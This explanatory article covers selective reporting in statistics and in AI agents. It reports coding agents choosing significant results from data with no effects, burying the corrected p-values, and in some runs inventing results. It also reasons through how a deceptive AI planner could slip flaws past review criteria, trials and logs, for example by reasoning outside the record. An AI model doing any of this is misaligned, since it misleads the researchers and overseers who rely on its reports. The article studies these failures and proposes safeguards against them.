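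For the joint test, the psychologist shuffles the labels "tea" and "water" among the students, as she did to get her original p-value, to simulate tea having no effect. This time she runs all eight analyses on each shuffled data set and records the median gap. The median gap in her real data is 2.25 words. A median at least that large, in either direction, turns up in roughly 7 percent of the shuffles, so the p-value for the whole set is about 0.07. Running eight analyses doesn't make a low p-value more likely when tea has no effect, because she runs the same eight on every shuffled data set. She could instead count how many of the eight are significant in the predicted direction and compare that count with the counts from the shuffled data.

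### Good analyses mixed with bad ones

The joint test treats every row as equally credible. In a multiverse analysis, "all pipelines are assumed to be correct", according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad argued in 2021 that this assumption is often false, and that when it is false, a multiverse can hide a real effect among many poor analyses.

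Suppose tea improves memory by making students more alert. The psychologist adds a fourth choice, whether to adjust for how alert the students felt after their drink, and now has 16 analyses. But the eight new ones remove the part of tea's effect that comes from alertness. If the adjustment cuts every gap by 1.5 words, the median falls from 2.25 words to 1.5, and the significant results go from three in eight to three in 16. The larger multiverse makes tea look less effective, although its effect hasn't changed. The choice about sleepers may not be arbitrary either. If the two students dozed off because they had drunk water instead of tea, leaving them out also removes part of the effect.

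Del Giudice and Gangestad ask researchers to justify each analytic option before including it in a multiverse. Options belong in the same multiverse if there is good reason to think they are equivalent. If one option is better in principle, for example because it measures memory more accurately, the researcher should use it and drop the other. When nobody knows whether the options are equivalent or one is better, they recommend running the multiverse as openly exploratory, without treating its median as an estimate of the true effect.

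A researcher can also choose which analyses go into the multiverse to suit the conclusion. If the psychologist always keeps the sleepers, she has four analyses, three of them significant, with a median gap of 2.65 words. A sceptic who always leaves them out also has four, none significant, with a median gap of 1.85 words. Each could truthfully claim to have tried every combination of the remaining choices.

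In the dispute over ideology and immigration, Borjas and Breznau ran 883 combinations of their own specifications and found an effect of ideology in 88 percent of them at a looser significance threshold of 0.10. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found an effect indistinguishable from zero in 81. Both sides studied the same teams and estimates but disagreed about which ways of coding disciplines and weighting estimates to include. In another version of their reply, Breznau and Borjas added that their critics had published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with every one, which they took as a sign that the checks might be biased too.

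Defenders of the method can answer part of this criticism. Simonsohn and his co-authors recommended running only specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. Under that rule, the alertness adjustment should not have been included in the tea multiverse. Publishing the full set also lets a reader who thinks the sleepers belong in the experiment ignore the last four rows of the table and see what remains, which is impossible when an article contains only the first row. A researcher can also preregister the list of choices so that she cannot trim it after seeing which options help.

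The second answer works less well when the multiverse is huge. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used specification curves to study digital technology and the well-being of more than 350,000 adolescents. One of their three data sets allowed over 600 million defensible specifications, so they ran a sample. They concluded that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two co-authors replied that the choices had made the harm look smaller, for instance by combining television with social media and by adjusting for factors through which technology might cause harm. Few readers could settle that disagreement by crossing out rows.

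### Does the method change conclusions or conduct?

Multiverse methods have undermined some conclusions and supported others. Simonsohn and his co-authors applied the specification curve to a study claiming that hurricanes with female names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Few of the 1,728 reasonable specifications gave a significant result. They also applied it to an experiment in which employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names, and that finding held in almost every analysis. The second result matters as much as the first, because a method that only discredited findings would be hard to trust.

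There is much less evidence on whether reporting many analyses changes researchers' conduct. In all of these examples, outsiders with no stake in the original result reanalysed other people's data, so the examples do not show that researchers would report their own work more honestly if journals required a multiverse. The experience of economics is discouraging. Its articles have long included robustness checks, which are alternative analyses that the authors choose, yet in Brodeur's earlier work, test statistics in economics journals still piled up just past the significance threshold.

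Sharing data and code may be a more dependable safeguard, since it lets someone else choose which alternative analyses to run. The reproduction rate was 85 percent in journals that require sharing, against 54 to 74 percent in SCORE. Within SCORE, the rate of approximate reproduction rose to 91 percent when authors had shared both data and code. Sharing may not account for the whole difference, because researchers who share voluntarily may also be more careful, and the two projects covered different fields and years.

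## Do AI agents that analyse data select their results too?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, for example to write and run code. A researcher can give one a data file and a question and get back a finished analysis within minutes. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20 percent of quantitative social scientists, and 39 percent of economists, regularly used coding agents.

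An agent faces the same choices of outcome, exclusions and adjustments as the tea psychologist, and it can try hundreds of combinations in the time she takes to try one. It also tends to look at the data first. When Gunsilius and his co-authors gave data on the minimum wage to about 3,000 copies of an agent, 98 percent ran some analysis before saving any script.

### Significant findings in data with no effects

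Gunsilius and colleagues tested what agents do when there is nothing to find by simulating 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme, and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, at six and 12 months. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants and the adjustments. The researchers told the agent that a team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

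A single test planned in advance would give a rate of 5 percent. The last column of the table shows how many independent tests would match each agent's rate.

| Agent | Reported a significant finding | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |

Choosing among 18 independent outcomes would produce a false positive only 60 percent of the time, so three of the four agents must also have varied which participants they included and which adjustments they made. Luna did much the same with real data. The researchers took three published economics experiments and either shuffled the treatment among the participants or invented one that nobody had received. Luna still reported a significant effect in 97 percent of 102 data sets.

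Luna's analyses were each sound on their own, and the false findings came from choosing among them. When the researchers ran Luna's programs on new data with no effects, the programs gave significant results 4 to 6 percent of the time, as valid tests should.

Arguably, the instructions invited this, and a report misleads nobody if it presents its finding as exploratory. The agents did disclose a good deal. Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests, typically more than 300 by their own count, while Luna corrected 58 percent. But none of them ever returned the corrected p-value as the headline number. Depending on the agent, only 7 to 25 percent of the reports on significant findings gave the corrected value in their opening, and 31 to 85 percent opened without a concrete reason for doubt. Someone who read only the opening would often have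 come away with a false finding and no warning.

The agents' corrections were also unreliable. On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Other copies of Sol, working on parts of the same data, counted from 6 to 194. Such a count also leaves out the analyses an agent would have run if the data had looked different, which is the problem Gelman and Loken described.

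### Replaying the agent

Nobody can rerun a human analyst on other data, but an agent is a program, so a researcher can reset it, give it other data and watch. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value in four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports one analysis, with its code and its p-value.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the reported code on each. They separate the subsamples where the p-value is at least as low as the original from the rest.
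3. They start fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, on subsamples of both kinds, and record how often each copy chooses the same analysis.
4. They divide how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks favourable by how often it chooses the analysis overall, and multiply the original p-value by this ratio.

If the agent's choice does not depend on the result, the ratio is 1 and the p-value stays the same. The tea psychologist tested whichever session had the bigger gap, so her ratio would be just under 2, and her p-value of 0.03 would become 0.059.

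They tried the method on the survey data from the many-analyst immigration project. Luna's request came from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to "lead with the most compelling finding". Luna ran the same regression on six questions about welfare and chose the one about support for the unemployed. It reported that support was lower in countries with more immigrants, with a p-value of 0.0123.

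The researchers then replayed Luna on 1,000 subsamples, each containing 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of the 500 favourable subsamples (15.8 percent) and 32 of the 500 others (6.4 percent). In 10,000 data sets where immigration has no effect, the p-value would be 0.0123 or lower in 123. At these rates, Luna would choose this analysis in about 19 of those 123 and about 632 of the other 9,877. About 3 percent of these 651 reported analyses would therefore have a p-value that low. This gives a corrected p-value of 0.0299, which is 2.42 times the original but still significant.

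After its first regression, Luna wrote in its log that running the others was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". But it then chose the unemployment question because that question had "the clearest negative estimate". The result was awkward for Luna's client, the think tank, so Luna was choosing by the strength of the evidence and not by the client's politics.

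In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not select its results. The data came from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The researchers asked each agent for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Three OpenAI models had ratios between 1.72 and 1.98, while Sonnet's was almost exactly 1. Sonnet wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It mentioned Card and Krueger's study in 19 percent of its logs, so it might have been relying on a known answer, but its ratio was still 1.01 after the researchers disguised the data. However, Sonnet reported a significant finding in 74 percent of the simulated trials with no effects.

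### What the correction assumes

The correction covers only the agent's choices, so the researcher must write the instructions before seeing any results. If she reads the first report and asks for something stronger, she adds a layer of selection that nobody can replay. The method also assumes that the p-value would have been valid if she had planned the analysis in advance, that the agent's code does what its report describes, and that the agent correctly identifies whether two analyses are the same. Gunsilius and colleagues call the assumption of honest and accurate reporting "trust your agent". For the minimum-wage data, they had a stronger model check Luna's judgements.

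The data must also consist of independent units. For the immigration surveys, the researchers drew whole countries, because people in the same country are not independent. The method doesn't yet cover time series or maps, where neighbouring observations are related.

The agent must also choose the same analysis often enough for the researchers to estimate a rate. In the simulation with no effects, 19 of Luna's 99 usable analyses never came up again in 640 replays, so the researchers could not estimate a rate for them and did not count them as significant.

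The most demanding assumption is that the agent selects results from the subsamples much as it does from the full data. An agent that notices a real effect in 2,000 people may miss it in 200 and then choose differently. Running more replays cannot fix this. The mathematical guarantee applies as the data grow and the subsamples become a small fraction of the whole, so it offers limited reassurance for subsamples of 16 countries out of 46.

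The correction worked well in the tests, reducing Luna's false-positive rate from 98 to 5.1 percent in the simulated trials and from 97 to 5.9 percent on the real data with no effects. But it also reduces statistical power. When the researchers made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent for a single test of employment planned in advance. A researcher who already knows what she wants to test is therefore better off writing down the test in advance.

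### Agents with opposing beliefs

The agents in those tests had instructions to find something compelling. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a stated belief would be enough. They used four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and 20 received the opposite. All 40 got the same data and instruction to analyse it rigorously, and none was told to p-hack or to reach a particular result. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one.

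The agents' conclusions followed their beliefs on all four questions. Those with pro-immigration beliefs tended to find that immigration raised support for welfare, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to find that it lowered support. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any real relationship.

Miao and colleagues also report that the gap was 72 percent as large as the one between human teams with opposing views on immigration. But they sorted the human teams by whether the researchers expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, and a researcher can expect that and still favour immigration. The evidence that the human teams' politics affected their results is also disputed.

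The researchers logged every model, so they could see that the beliefs affected the results partly through exploration. The two sides' average estimates were nearly the same in the first round and drifted apart as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. For example, two agents found a similar negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent result, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs were also more likely to measure immigration by yearly arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and less likely to use the number of immigrants already living in a country, which tended to give negative ones.

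The other route was selecting which result to report. After ten rounds, each agent had 100 results to choose from, and the one it reported was closer to its assigned belief than the average result of the last round. Both routes contributed substantially on all four questions. Asking an analyst to list every model she ran would expose selective reporting, but the first route would be harder to detect because the listed results would already be skewed.

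### Whether reviewers can spot the selection

Review did little to expose the selection. An AI reviewer from a different company found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86 percent). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78 percent). The AI reviewer passed reports from opposing sides at similar rates. All the reviewers saw a structured summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as a typical article, but nothing about the other 99 models.

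These pass rates may make the agents look better than they are. Before the review, another AI agent checked each report's code and repaired faulty statistics. The human reviewers also often disagreed with one another, and the average reviewer passed 69 percent of the reports. Still, a reviewer who judges each analysis on its merits can accept two opposite conclusions from the same data, because the fault is in how the agent chose the analysis.

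Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four older models on three data sets: the red-card data, a trial of AI help for programmers, and American election surveys. An AI auditor read the whole transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results, and rejected a third of the runs, some because the agent had invented its results.

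Each agent also received one of five kinds of instruction. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was plausible, some that it was implausible, and some nothing about its plausibility. Others were told to look for analyses that supported it, either within conventional practice or with open encouragement to p-hack. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those told it was implausible and those encouraged to p-hack, depending on the data set. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which agents were told to seek support, compared with 21 to 23 percent of the others. These rejections narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it.

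According to Miao and colleagues, Samuel Asher and colleagues at Stanford similarly found in 2026 that explicit prompting could get agents to inflate estimates, but that a slanted request alone had only modest effects.

Bertran and colleagues found that belief alone matters little, while Miao and colleagues found that it can reverse a conclusion. The studies used different models and different kinds of belief, since a political position is more than an opinion about one hypothesis. Miao's agents also had to fit 100 models each, which gave a small leaning many chances to affect the result. Bertran's team fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, but this cannot explain the difference, because Miao's team tried that too and still found a gap.

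### How unusual is the reported analysis?

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value". It is the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data, drawn from all those that someone might have run, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value instead compares the result with those that the same analysis might give on other data. To calculate the m-value, a researcher finds the share of analyses whose results are at least as high as the reported one and the share whose results are at least as low, and doubles the smaller share.

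In the multiverse analysis of the tea experiment, the published gap of three words was the largest of eight. One analysis in eight gives a gap at least that large, so the m-value is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. That is the lowest m-value eight analyses can give, so the method needs many more. Miao's team gets them from AI agents, some with opposing beliefs and some neutral, and keeps every analysis that passes review. For the immigration question, this produced 4,392 analyses for about $100.

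They then compared 897 estimates from the human teams with this collection. If the teams had picked analyses at random from it, 5 percent of their estimates would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5 percent overall, and 40 percent among the statistically significant estimates. Miao's team considers this consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model the agents never tried, so some estimates may look extreme because the agents' collection is incomplete.

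The m-value depends on which analyses go into the collection. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration beliefs would make a strongly negative estimate look more ordinary, even though the estimate and the data stayed the same. The earlier objection to multiverse analysis also applies, because a careful analysis can look extreme among many poor ones. But when Miao's team built a collection with a different company's agent, the human estimates had very similar m-values, so the choice of agent may matter less than the choice of beliefs.

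The m-value and the replay correction can also give different impressions of the same result. Luna's finding about support for the unemployed had a ratio of 2.42, which is clear evidence of selection, but its m-value was 0.23. About 12 percent of the 811 analyses that other agents had tried were at least as negative, so the result was fairly ordinary. The replay correction estimates how far the p-value overstates the evidence against chance, whereas the m-value shows whether other analysts would have found something similar in the same data. If those data contain a fluke, all of the analysts may find it.

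### When a language model labels the data

Researchers also use language models to produce the data they analyse. For example, a model might label thousands of film reviews as positive or negative, and a researcher might then test whether the labels differ between groups. She has to choose a model and its settings and write the instructions, and each choice can change the labels. In 2025 Joachim Baumann and colleagues showed that such choices can bias the conclusions researchers draw from labelled text. A researcher could rewrite her instructions until the difference became significant and report only the final version.

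Ordinary preregistration offers little protection here, because she can try out every version on the model before she registers one. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest that she register the instructions, the analysis and a rule for which future models qualify, and then run the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards. This prevents her from tuning her instructions to that model before she registers them. Among the four companies they followed, the median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

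The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, all of which the researchers assumed were written by people. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The later day should be lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 versions of the instructions and settings on 20 models. They counted a version as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the later day at least 53 percent of the time. Successful hacks failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a test the researchers had preregistered, the hacks failed in six of seven cases.

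The diary result is weaker than it looks, because many of the "hacks" may have been noise. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would pick the later day at least 53 times in about 31 percent of runs. In the published results, about a quarter of usable combinations of model and instructions passed the 53 percent mark. If passing on one model had no bearing on passing on the next, about three quarters of the hacks would fail to carry over, and 73 percent did. A fresh run still protects against a researcher who picks a lucky result. But the diary test provides little evidence about instructions that bias every model in the same direction, because those would probably work on the next model too.

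### What intent could mean for an agent

An agent's log contains stated reasons, which are useful evidence about what the agent did but a poor guide to whether the results influenced it. Intent may therefore be no easier to establish for an agent than for a person. Luna, for example, described its search as a breadth check and then chose the clearest result. OpenAI also releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, so the log may leave out the comparison that determined the choice.

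The replay ratio measures only how much an agent's choice depends on the result, not why the agent made it. The ratio can't be used to tell an agent that is trying to impress its user from one that sincerely treats the clearest estimate as the most informative, but it is enough for a reader who wants to know how far to trust the p-value. On the minimum-wage data, the Gunsilius team found signs of both habit and selection. Luna's copies chose each measure of employment at least twice as often when it gave the lowest p-value, and in one case 12.6 times as often. But they also had a favourite measure, which they used 39 percent of the time even when another would have given a lower p-value.

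The user's intent still matters. Someone who tells an agent to p-hack, or runs it 20 times and keeps the best report, has selected the result just as if they had done the analysis themselves. A harder case is the researcher who asks in good faith for a compelling finding and copies the headline p-value into an article. She may not know how many analyses the agent ran to get it, although the report often includes the number further down.

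### How quickly the findings date

Findings about particular models may soon go out of date. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the original instructions on a corrected version of the data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, they got almost the same result. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect that matched its assigned belief.

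Owen Queen and James Zou, a co-author of the original experiment, reported in November 2026 that most findings about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months of publication. The models that Bertran and colleagues tested were a generation or more behind by then.

Newer agents can still select their results. Luna ignored its assigned beliefs about immigration, but when its instructions made the ordinary request for a compelling finding, it reported a significant result in 97 of 99 usable trials with no effects. The four rates in the simulation come from models of the same period, so they cannot show whether agents are getting better or worse, and the next versions may behave differently. The replay correction should remain useful for longer than the rates, because researchers estimate the ratio afresh for the agent, instructions and data they are using.

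## What carries over to reviewing plans written by AI systems?

The people who approved most of the agents' reports in the last section saw one analysis and knew nothing about the other 99. People who review plans written by AI systems are often in the same position. In the earlier hospital example, an AI planner, meaning a system that proposes a course of action for people to approve or reject, recommended moving patient records to a new supplier. The hospital's managers read one plan, and they may not know how many others the planner drafted or why it dropped them.

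An AI planner that drafts many plans and submits the most attractive one can mislead people, even if each draft is defensible and it hides nothing on purpose. People who think about reviewing AI plans usually assume instead that the planner is either fallible or adversarial. A fallible planner makes honest mistakes, and careful review should catch most of them. An adversarial planner hides its aims, so its plans will contain whatever its reviewers are bad at noticing.

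In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler proposes an arrangement that does this kind of selection routinely. Some AI models would generate many different plans, others would criticise and compare them, and separate agents would carry out the chosen plan step by step, with budgets and schedules. He wants to avoid relying on a single powerful system that makes its own plans and carries them out. He thinks the arrangement suits large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. In a follow-up, *Role Architectures*, people make the final choice, and AI systems help by evaluating and explaining the options.

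Drexler stresses that most plans are discarded in routine operation. This helps because nobody has to trust any particular plan, and reviewers can throw out the badly explained ones. But the plan that reaches the managers has been chosen over competing plans, and this kind of selection favours plans that the critics overrate.

### The best of a hundred plans

Suppose the planner drafts 100 plans for moving the hospital's records, and each would save $10 million over five years. Its estimates of the savings are unbiased, with normally distributed random errors that have a standard deviation of $1 million. If the planner submits the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about $12.5 million, because the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The managers could check the estimation method and find nothing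 wrong with it, but on average they would still save about $2.5 million less than they expected.

The same effect turned a two-word difference from tea into a published gap of 3.4 words. Decision researchers call it the optimizer's curse, a term from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The disappointment shrinks as the true differences between the options grow, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 that fixed an error in their simulation of a choice among three options. The table measures gaps and disappointment in standard deviations of the estimation error.

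| Gap between the options' true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of one. So a decision-maker can pick the right option nearly three times in four and still overestimate its value by half a standard deviation.

The managers can be disappointed and still have chosen well. Suppose the true savings of the 100 plans also vary, with a standard deviation of $1 million. The winning estimate will then be about $3.5 million above the average plan, and the winner will really be about $1.8 million better than average. The managers should choose it but expect only about half of its estimated advantage. In general, the fraction to expect is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance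 of the errors. This is a simple version of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. Andrew Gelman recalls in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he and two co-authors published a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler.

To use the correction, the managers need to know how much plans of this kind really differ, and they can't learn that from the planner's own estimates.

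### How a flawed plan gets past review

Noise exaggerates the value of a good plan, but selection can also let a bad one through. Suppose that every plan the planner can write has a serious flaw, and that the managers miss such a flaw 5 percent of the time, independently for each plan. If the planner writes another plan whenever they reject one, up to 100 plans, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. The same formula gives the tea psychologist's chance of a false positive.

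An approval is therefore weaker evidence that a plan is sound when the planner has had more attempts. Suppose the planner can write sound plans for half of its problems and only flawed plans for the other half, and that managers always approve a sound plan. If it gets one attempt per problem, about 5 percent of the approved plans will be flawed. If it gets 100 attempts per problem, about half will be flawed, the same as if nobody reviewed the plans.

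The 99.4 percent figure depends on the managers' misses being independent. If all 100 plans share the same flaw, such as a missing exit clause, and the managers either know to look for it or don't, the plans all pass or fail together, and the chance that at least one gets through stays at 5 percent. Real reviews are somewhere between these two cases.

Flaws can also make a plan more likely to be chosen, because a plan that leaves out the cost of retraining staff looks cheaper. Suppose 95 of the 100 plans are sound and equally good, and the other five each leave out a cost of $2 million. If the noise is the same as before, the planner's top choice will be one of the flawed five about 80 percent of the time. A random pick would be flawed only 5 percent of the time.

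### Rules that managers set in advance

Science's remedies for selective reporting can be adapted to reviewing plans. Just as researchers preregister their analyses, managers can list their criteria before the planner starts. They might ask for the total cost over five years including retraining, no more than four hours without access to records, and a fixed price for leaving the supplier later. The planner then couldn't report only the criteria that suit the supplier it prefers.

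This assumes that the managers know what matters before they see any options and can write it down precisely. A vague criterion such as "good value" would do little to restrain a planner, just as vague plans did little to restrain researchers. The managers will also learn things from the plans, perhaps that one supplier stores records abroad. They can then add a criterion if they say so and apply it to every plan.

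A planner that was deliberately deceiving the managers would meet every criterion and put the harm somewhere else, for instance in a clause that lets the supplier sell patient data. Showing it the criteria in advance makes this easier, but a planner that doesn't know about the four-hour limit will produce unusable plans. The managers could share the requirements but keep some of their checks secret.

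Registered reports suggest that reviewers should also approve the test of a plan before anyone knows the result. The managers might agree to move one ward's records first and decide beforehand how many missing records would make them abandon the plan. If they decide afterwards, the planner can explain away a bad result. This works only if one ward is a fair guide to the whole hospital. A deceptive planner could behave well during the trial and differently later. It could also propose a test that it already knows the plan will pass, much as a researcher can preregister a design that she expects to work.

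Some AI research already uses a version of this rule. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devise ways to correct known faults in AI models. An automated reviewer approves each method before it runs, and benchmarks the researchers chose beforehand measure whether it worked. The paper also discusses the possibility that a method secretly uses benchmark data and still passes review.

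*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI systems register their hypotheses in a machine-readable archive before running any test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for studies in which AI agents are the participants. Neither paper tests its proposal in a trial.

Thomas and colleagues want autonomous research systems to commit to a procedure before the model that will run it exists. They acknowledge that someone could privately register many procedures and report only the one that still gave the desired answer. In their trial, at least one set of instructions could still produce the desired answer on four of the six models released after they registered the study. An advance commitment is therefore weak evidence unless reviewers can see all the commitments the same person or system made.

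### Other assumptions and rejected plans

As in multiverse analysis, a reviewer can check how the ranking of plans changes under other reasonable assumptions. The hospital might not know how fast its records will grow, how much the supplier will raise its prices, or how long staff will take to learn the new system. Trying three values for each gives 27 versions of the comparison. If the recommended supplier wins in 25 of them, the assumptions hardly matter. If it wins in only four, the managers should ask why the planner chose one of those four sets of assumptions.

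As with the multiverse of the tea experiment, this works only if the assumptions on the list cover the important uncertainties and none of them are silly. The reruns share their inputs, so a wrong price quote affects all 27 versions. And a planner that knows the list can run the 27 versions on each of its drafts and submit the one that looks most robust. Someone other than the planner should therefore choose the variations after the plan has been submitted. Even then, a deceptive planner could rely on an assumption that nobody would think to vary.

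A log of rejected plans lets the managers judge how much to discount the winning plan's estimate. If the planner wrote only one plan, the managers have no reason to cut an unbiased estimate of $12.5 million. If the planner chose that plan over 99 others with similar estimates, the true figure is probably closer to $10 million. The log has to be complete, so software that the planner can't control should write it. Someone also has to judge how different the plans were, because 100 small variations on one idea count as far fewer than 100 separate plans.

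*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking brain-imaging analyses run by AI agents. The system compares the number of tests the agent declared, the number in its log and the number the code ran, then corrects the p-value using the largest. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) requires AI research systems to keep a version-controlled log of every trial, so that researchers can check whether a system tested several models and reported only the best.

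A deceptive planner could search outside the log, for example in unrecorded reasoning. It could also fill the log with 99 bad plans to make its favourite win by a wide margin. A commenter on Drexler's post was more optimistic, arguing that a deceptive answer will disagree with other agents' answers and leave a record, and that people will stop using a model once they catch it. But comparing answers works only if the other agents don't make the same mistake.

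### Evaluating the winner again

In the example, the managers could hire a consultant to estimate the savings from the chosen plan without seeing the planner's figure or the other 99 plans. Her estimate will also have errors, but they did not affect which plan was chosen, so on average it will equal the true $10 million.

The best evidence for this remedy comes from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), which studied language models that improve their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and a program scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current version. The researchers then measured the final version's accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. In a preregistered experiment, the selection score was 13 to 20 points too high when selection used 16 questions and 1 to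 5 points too high when it used 256.

They found the same problem in GEPA, an existing tool for improving instructions. On a set of banking questions, GEPA's own score implied a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. On a set of mathematics problems, it implied a gain of 6.2 points, but accuracy had fallen by 0.9.

In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the first and the latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average exaggeration in the reported gain, and took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search itself. The typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That is still about as large as a typical gain, so a fresh score can't settle whether a small improvement is real.

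It also didn't lead to better choices. Hu and Tang tried a rule that selected the best version on half of the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Loops that used this rule ended 1.6 points below loops that simply kept the best score, a difference that could be due to chance. So the hospital's consultant could tell the managers what to expect from the plan, but they shouldn't count on her to find a better one.

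An agent can also check itself. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent that was improving instructions scored its best version again, and the score was 4.2 points lower. It concluded that it would need consistent gains of three to five points to trust any change.

A second evaluation helps only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines a common way of evaluating a decision rule, in which a statistical model predicts what would have happened under that rule. Analysts often defend this method by saying that their model is accurate, that the data come from a randomised experiment, or that they used separate data for choosing and evaluating the rule. The paper shows that large false benefits can appear even when all three are true. If the consultant relies on the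 same kind of forecast as the planner, splitting the data between them may not be enough.

The managers also have to use the consultant sparingly. If they ask the planner for another plan whenever the consultant's estimate disappoints them, they will eventually get one that she overrates too. A deceptive planner could choose a flaw that she is also likely to miss, or one that appears only after the hospital has signed the contract.

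### Where plans differ from experiments

The optimizer's curse applies even to a single decision, since the winning estimate is still too high on average. But the hospital will move its records only once, so its managers can't discover the error and correct it by repeating the move, as scientists can by repeating an experiment. They can partly make up for this by comparing what other hospitals saved with what those hospitals had expected to save. For an entirely new kind of plan, there may be no such record.

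Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a more serious case, in which AI agents research whether the next generation of AI systems is safe. In most fields, later work exposes mistakes that earlier reviewers missed. Here, they argue, an overconfident safety assessment could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

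Plans also lack a null distribution, the range of results that chance alone would produce. The managers can't find one by shuffling labels, as the tea psychologist could. For AI instructions scored on many questions, researchers can construct something similar. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) calculates that if an optimizer tried nine versions of its instructions on 100 questions, and none was really better than the original, the best would still typically appear to gain 2.6 points, and about one time in 20 more than 4.6. The managers might do something like this by giving the planner an invented problem in which all the suppliers are equally good and seeing how large an advantage it reports for the supplier it recommends. This would resemble the employment trials with no real effects, but the planner might treat an invented problem differently from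 a real one.

Searching also takes a planner much less effort than it takes a scientist. If errors are normally distributed, the extra searching adds only modestly to the overstatement, because the best-looking of 10,000 equally good plans looks about 3.9 standard deviations too good, compared with 2.5 for the best-looking of 100. Rare large mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 1,000 overstates its savings by $10 million because the planner entered a monthly fee as a yearly one. A set of 100 plans has about a 10 percent chance of including this mistake, but a set of 10,000 almost certainly includes it, and one of the plans containing it will look best.

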